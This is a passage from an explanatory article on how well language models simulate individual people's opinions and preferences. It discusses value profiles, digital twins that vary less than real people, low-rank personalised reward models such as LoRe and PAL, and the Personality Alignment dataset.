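The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's actual rating. If a profile raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.74, so the profile provides 0.26 bits.

On all four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the past ratings. They usually provided more information than demographics, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. In one of the four datasets, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as if it were a rater, so that dataset contains no individual people. They also had no retest to compare with, so we don't know how much information about each person the past ratings left out.

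These results could mean that models reduce a person to a few broad features, or that a few broad features are enough to answer most of the questions. Park and colleagues have evidence that models fail to use some of the information in their prompts. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0% with the interviews and surveys. After fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions, it scored 75.2% with the same information. A version fine-tuned with only demographics reached 62.2%, so learning the sample's usual answers can't account for the 75.2%.

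Compressing an interview into one vector hurt prediction far more. Park and colleagues computed embeddings for sections of each transcript, averaged them, and trained a classifier to predict GSS answers from the average. It was right 61.6% of the time, about the same as a classifier given only five demographic facts (62.1%). Claude scored 69.4% by reading the same transcripts. Keeping anywhere from 32 to 512 principal components made little difference. The averaged embedding had lost most of what was particular to each person, at least in any form a classifier trained on about 840 people could use.

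### Simulated people are too alike

In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also resembled stereotypes. Even when twins were given a person's 500 previous answers, their responses were closer on average to those of twins given only demographics (a difference of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252). Some of the 0.252 is noise in people's answers, which no twin could be expected to match.

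When Park and colleagues repeated this comparison, the pattern reversed for twins given both interviews and surveys, which agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with the demographic prediction on 69%. Twins given only the interview or only the survey still agreed slightly more often with the demographic prediction.

Richer prompts and fine-tuning also restored much of the variation on the GSS, as the table shows.

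| Source of the answers | Spread, relative to people | First principal component's share of the variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.70 | 43% | 60.4% |
| The person's own paragraph | 0.56 | 21% | 59.7% |
| Interview and survey | 0.87 | 24% | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned Qwen | 0.90 | 21% | 75.2% |
| People | 1 | 14% | 79.5% on the retest |

Given only demographics, the model exaggerated how much a single axis explains people's opinions. But its answers were less concentrated on one axis when it was given the paragraph people wrote about themselves than when it was given their interview or survey, and they were also the least accurate. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, which weakens the correlations between answers.

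Predictions can vary less than people's answers even when the model has made no mistake. If predictions correlate at 0.2 with people's answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error will vary a fifth as much as people do. Prediction also strengthens the correlations between answers, as it did with questionnaires. When a standard classifier that isn't a language model predicted the same GSS answers, the first component accounted for 20% of the variance. Much of the remaining concentration in the best twins may therefore be unrelated to how language models represent people.

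Fine-tuning doesn't reliably restore variation. In the economic games, the fine-tuned Qwen predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on 500 examples from *Twin-2K-500*, was 69.61% accurate, slightly worse than with prompting alone.

### Reward models with a few shared dimensions

Some systems for personalising chatbots assume from the start that people differ along only a few dimensions. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Normally, one reward model serves everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead learn a small number B of shared reward functions and give each user their own mixture of them:

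pᵢ = wᵢ₁R₁ + wᵢ₂R₂ + … + wᵢ_B R_B

Here pᵢ is user i's reward for a response, the R's are the shared functions, and the user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The probability that the user prefers response c to response r is

1 / (1 + e^−(pᵢ(c) − pᵢ(r)))

Suppose one function rewards brevity and the other rewards detail. A short response scores 3 for brevity and 1 for detail, and a long one scores 1 and 2. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are 2.6 and 1.2, so there is an 80% chance that they prefer the short response. With the weights reversed, the rewards are 1.4 and 1.8, and the chance falls to 40%.

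If we put all users' rewards in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each response, every row is a weighted mixture of the same B rows. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank. The system can therefore personalise to a new user by learning only a few weights.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use a similar idea with distances. Each user has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes:

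aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢ_K p_K

These weights are also non-negative and add up to 1, so every user lies between the prototypes. The model can't represent a difference between users if no two prototypes differ in that way.

Bose and colleagues compared both methods with a single reward model on three datasets. The figures are the percentage of held-out comparisons each method predicted correctly, where chance is 50%.

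| Users | One model for everyone | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 synthetic users with very diverse preferences | 86.4 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| 40 workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| 1,286 people rating chatbot responses | 62.5 | 64.9 | 71.0 |

The synthetic users provide no evidence on whether human preferences are low-rank, since Bose and colleagues created them by mixing ten existing reward models. The chatbot data are more useful because they come from real people. On those data, LoRe reached 71.0% on new users with an average of fewer than four comparisons from each, a surprisingly large gain from so little information. Swapping the weights between users would show how much of that gain comes from knowing the individual.

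### Why a few dimensions can fit so well

The number of dimensions that predicts best depends partly on how many answers each person has given. In a simple linear model, estimating one more weight from n answers adds an error of about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise in a single answer. Leaving that dimension out costs v, the variance it explains. The extra dimension therefore helps only if

v > σ²/n

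With σ² = 1 and four answers per person, any dimension that explains a variance of less than 0.25 makes predictions worse, unless the method pulls uncertain weights towards the average. With 50 answers, the threshold falls to 0.02. So a model with few dimensions can predict best in a test with four answers per person, even if people differ in dozens of ways.

Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two, four or eight groups and gave each group one value profile, which comes close to testing the number of dimensions. Predictions improved with more groups, by an amount that depended on the subject. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information for the toxicity of chatbot conversations and 51% for political opinions. With eight groups, the predictions were about as good as when every rater had their own profile. Grouping worked less well for hate speech and for a broad set of moral judgements.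 The number of groups can also exceed the number of dimensions, since eight groups could come from scoring high or low on each of only three dimensions.

The two groups for toxicity were roughly people who tolerate offensive language and people who are sensitive to it. That is unsurprising when every question asks how toxic something is. Suppose each person has a list of preferences θ, each question draws on those preferences in proportions x, and the answer is θ·x. The full table of answers is then

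P = ΘXᵀ

where Θ has a row for each person and X has a row for each question. The rank of P can't exceed the rank of either Θ or X. If the questions vary in only two ways, two dimensions will fit all the answers perfectly, however many ways the people differ.

For example, suppose Ruth gives honesty a weight of 7 and loyalty a weight of 4, and Ines does the reverse. Their answers to a hundred questions about acts that are both honest and loyal would be identical and fit on one dimension. An act that is honest but disloyal scores 3 for Ruth and −3 for Ines. If only one question in a hundred involves such a conflict, a model that ignores the difference between the two women loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

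Preference datasets may hide differences between people. Chen and colleagues argue that the rigid rubrics used to collect current datasets "wash away heterogeneity". When annotators follow the same detailed instructions on what makes a good summary, their answers will agree more than their own preferences do.

### The Personality Alignment dataset

The largest dataset for matching models to individual personalities has the same limitation. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaire answers from 307,313 people for the Big Five and 18,192 for the dark triad. For the Big Five, a model receives a person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire and predicts their answers to a 300-item questionnaire. For the dark triad, it receives 18 answers and predicts nine others. The score is the average difference between the predicted and actual answers,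 and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 4.

Zhu and colleagues also developed a steering method that adjusts a model to each person. It finds the parts of the model whose activations best track the person's answers, then searches for how much to shift each part's activations. They report that Llama-3-8B with this method outperformed GPT-4o.

The test is narrower than the size of the dataset suggests. All the Big Five items measure the same five traits, so a model could do well with only five numbers per person. The score also rewards typical answers, as accuracy did for the four surveyors. For each questionnaire, the researchers tested only the person closest to the centre of each of 300 clusters. This covers a wide range of profiles, but it favours the most typical person in each cluster over those with unusual combinations of answers.

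A questionnaire can reveal more if its questions separate people. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, a proposal that hasn't been tested, suggests training a model on many people's answers and having it guess which person gave them. The best next question is the one whose answer most raises the probability the model assigns to the right person. In the ideal case, ten yes-or-no questions could pick out one person among 1,024, because each would halve the number of candidates. Asking whether honesty is good would eliminate hardly anyone, but asking people to choose between honesty and loyalty could separate those who rank the two differently.
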